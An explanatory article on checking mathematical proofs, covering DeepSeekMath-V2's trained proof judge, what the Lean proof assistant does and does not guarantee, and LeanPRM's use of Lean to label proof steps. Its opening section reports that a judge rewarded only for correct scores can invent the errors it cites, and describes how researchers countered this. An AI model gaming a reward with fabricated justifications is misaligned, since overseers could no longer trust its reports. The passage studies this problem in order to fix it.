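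Rewarding a judge only for correct scores has a weakness, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Their judge gives a proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and its basic reward is:

reward = 1 − |judge's score − expert's score|

A judge can earn the full reward for correctly scoring a flawed proof at 0 even if it invents the error it reports. The researchers trained a second model to rate whether the reported errors were real and justified the score, and multiplied the judge's reward by that rating. The second model's average rating of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the judge's scores. These ratings are not an independent measure of the improvement, because the judge was trained to raise them.

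Shao and colleagues then used the judge to train a model that writes proofs. As the writer improved, the judge became more likely to miss its errors in a single check. The researchers ran many checks on each new proof, had the second model confirm any reported errors, and used the results to train the judge further. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

For the hardest problems, the final model searched for a proof that passed 64 checks. Experts confirmed complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. These results show that a trained judge can guide a successful search, but they do not measure the judge's false acceptance rate, because the experts assessed only the highest-scoring proofs.

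### What proof assistants guarantee

A proof assistant such as Lean replaces a judge's opinion of each step with a mechanical check. The author writes the statement and the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference against fixed rules. If Lean accepts a complete proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms used, barring a fault in the software. Persuasive writing has no effect on the check, and Lean rejects a proof with a missing case. A reader should still check for unproved placeholders and extra axioms, which Lean can list.

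Lean does not know what the author meant to prove. Suppose someone wants to state that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and writes:

There are infinitely many pairs of different primes *p* and *q* with (*q* − *p*)² ≤ 4.

With ordinary subtraction, this is equivalent to the intended statement, the twin prime conjecture. But Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. Any pair in which *q* is smaller than *p*, such as *p* = 11 and *q* = 2, then meets the condition. This makes the formal statement trivial, and Lean would accept a short, valid proof of it.

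A person or an LLM judge therefore has to compare the formal statement, and the definitions it uses, with the intended claim. The statement and definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, so this is easier than checking every step. Testing examples can help, as with the pair 11 and 2, which exposes the mistake here. But no mechanical check can establish that a formal statement matches the intended claim.

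A Lean proof also doesn't show that an earlier proof in ordinary language was correct. The person or model that translated it into Lean may have filled a gap or found a different argument. This matters to an examiner marking a student's work, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

Failure to produce a Lean proof is weak evidence of an error, because the translation may be too difficult. Barkallah and colleagues point out that Lean's libraries still lack much of the material needed for modern research, and that formalising a result can take experts months or years even with substantial help from AI. However, models can now formalise many new results, including many of those OpenAI released in October 2026.

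Lean can also help to train judges for proofs that nobody has formalised. *LeanPRM* (2026) used it to label the steps of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language, then trained judges on the labels. These judges don't need Lean to check a new proof. They beat judges trained on human labels on four of five benchmarks, though the human labels came from a different set of solutions. The paper did not test labels from an LLM judge on the same proofs, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from Lean's accuracy and how much from training on proofs. The flawed examples were also all mistakes made by Claude, which may not cover the full range of errors that a judge will meet.
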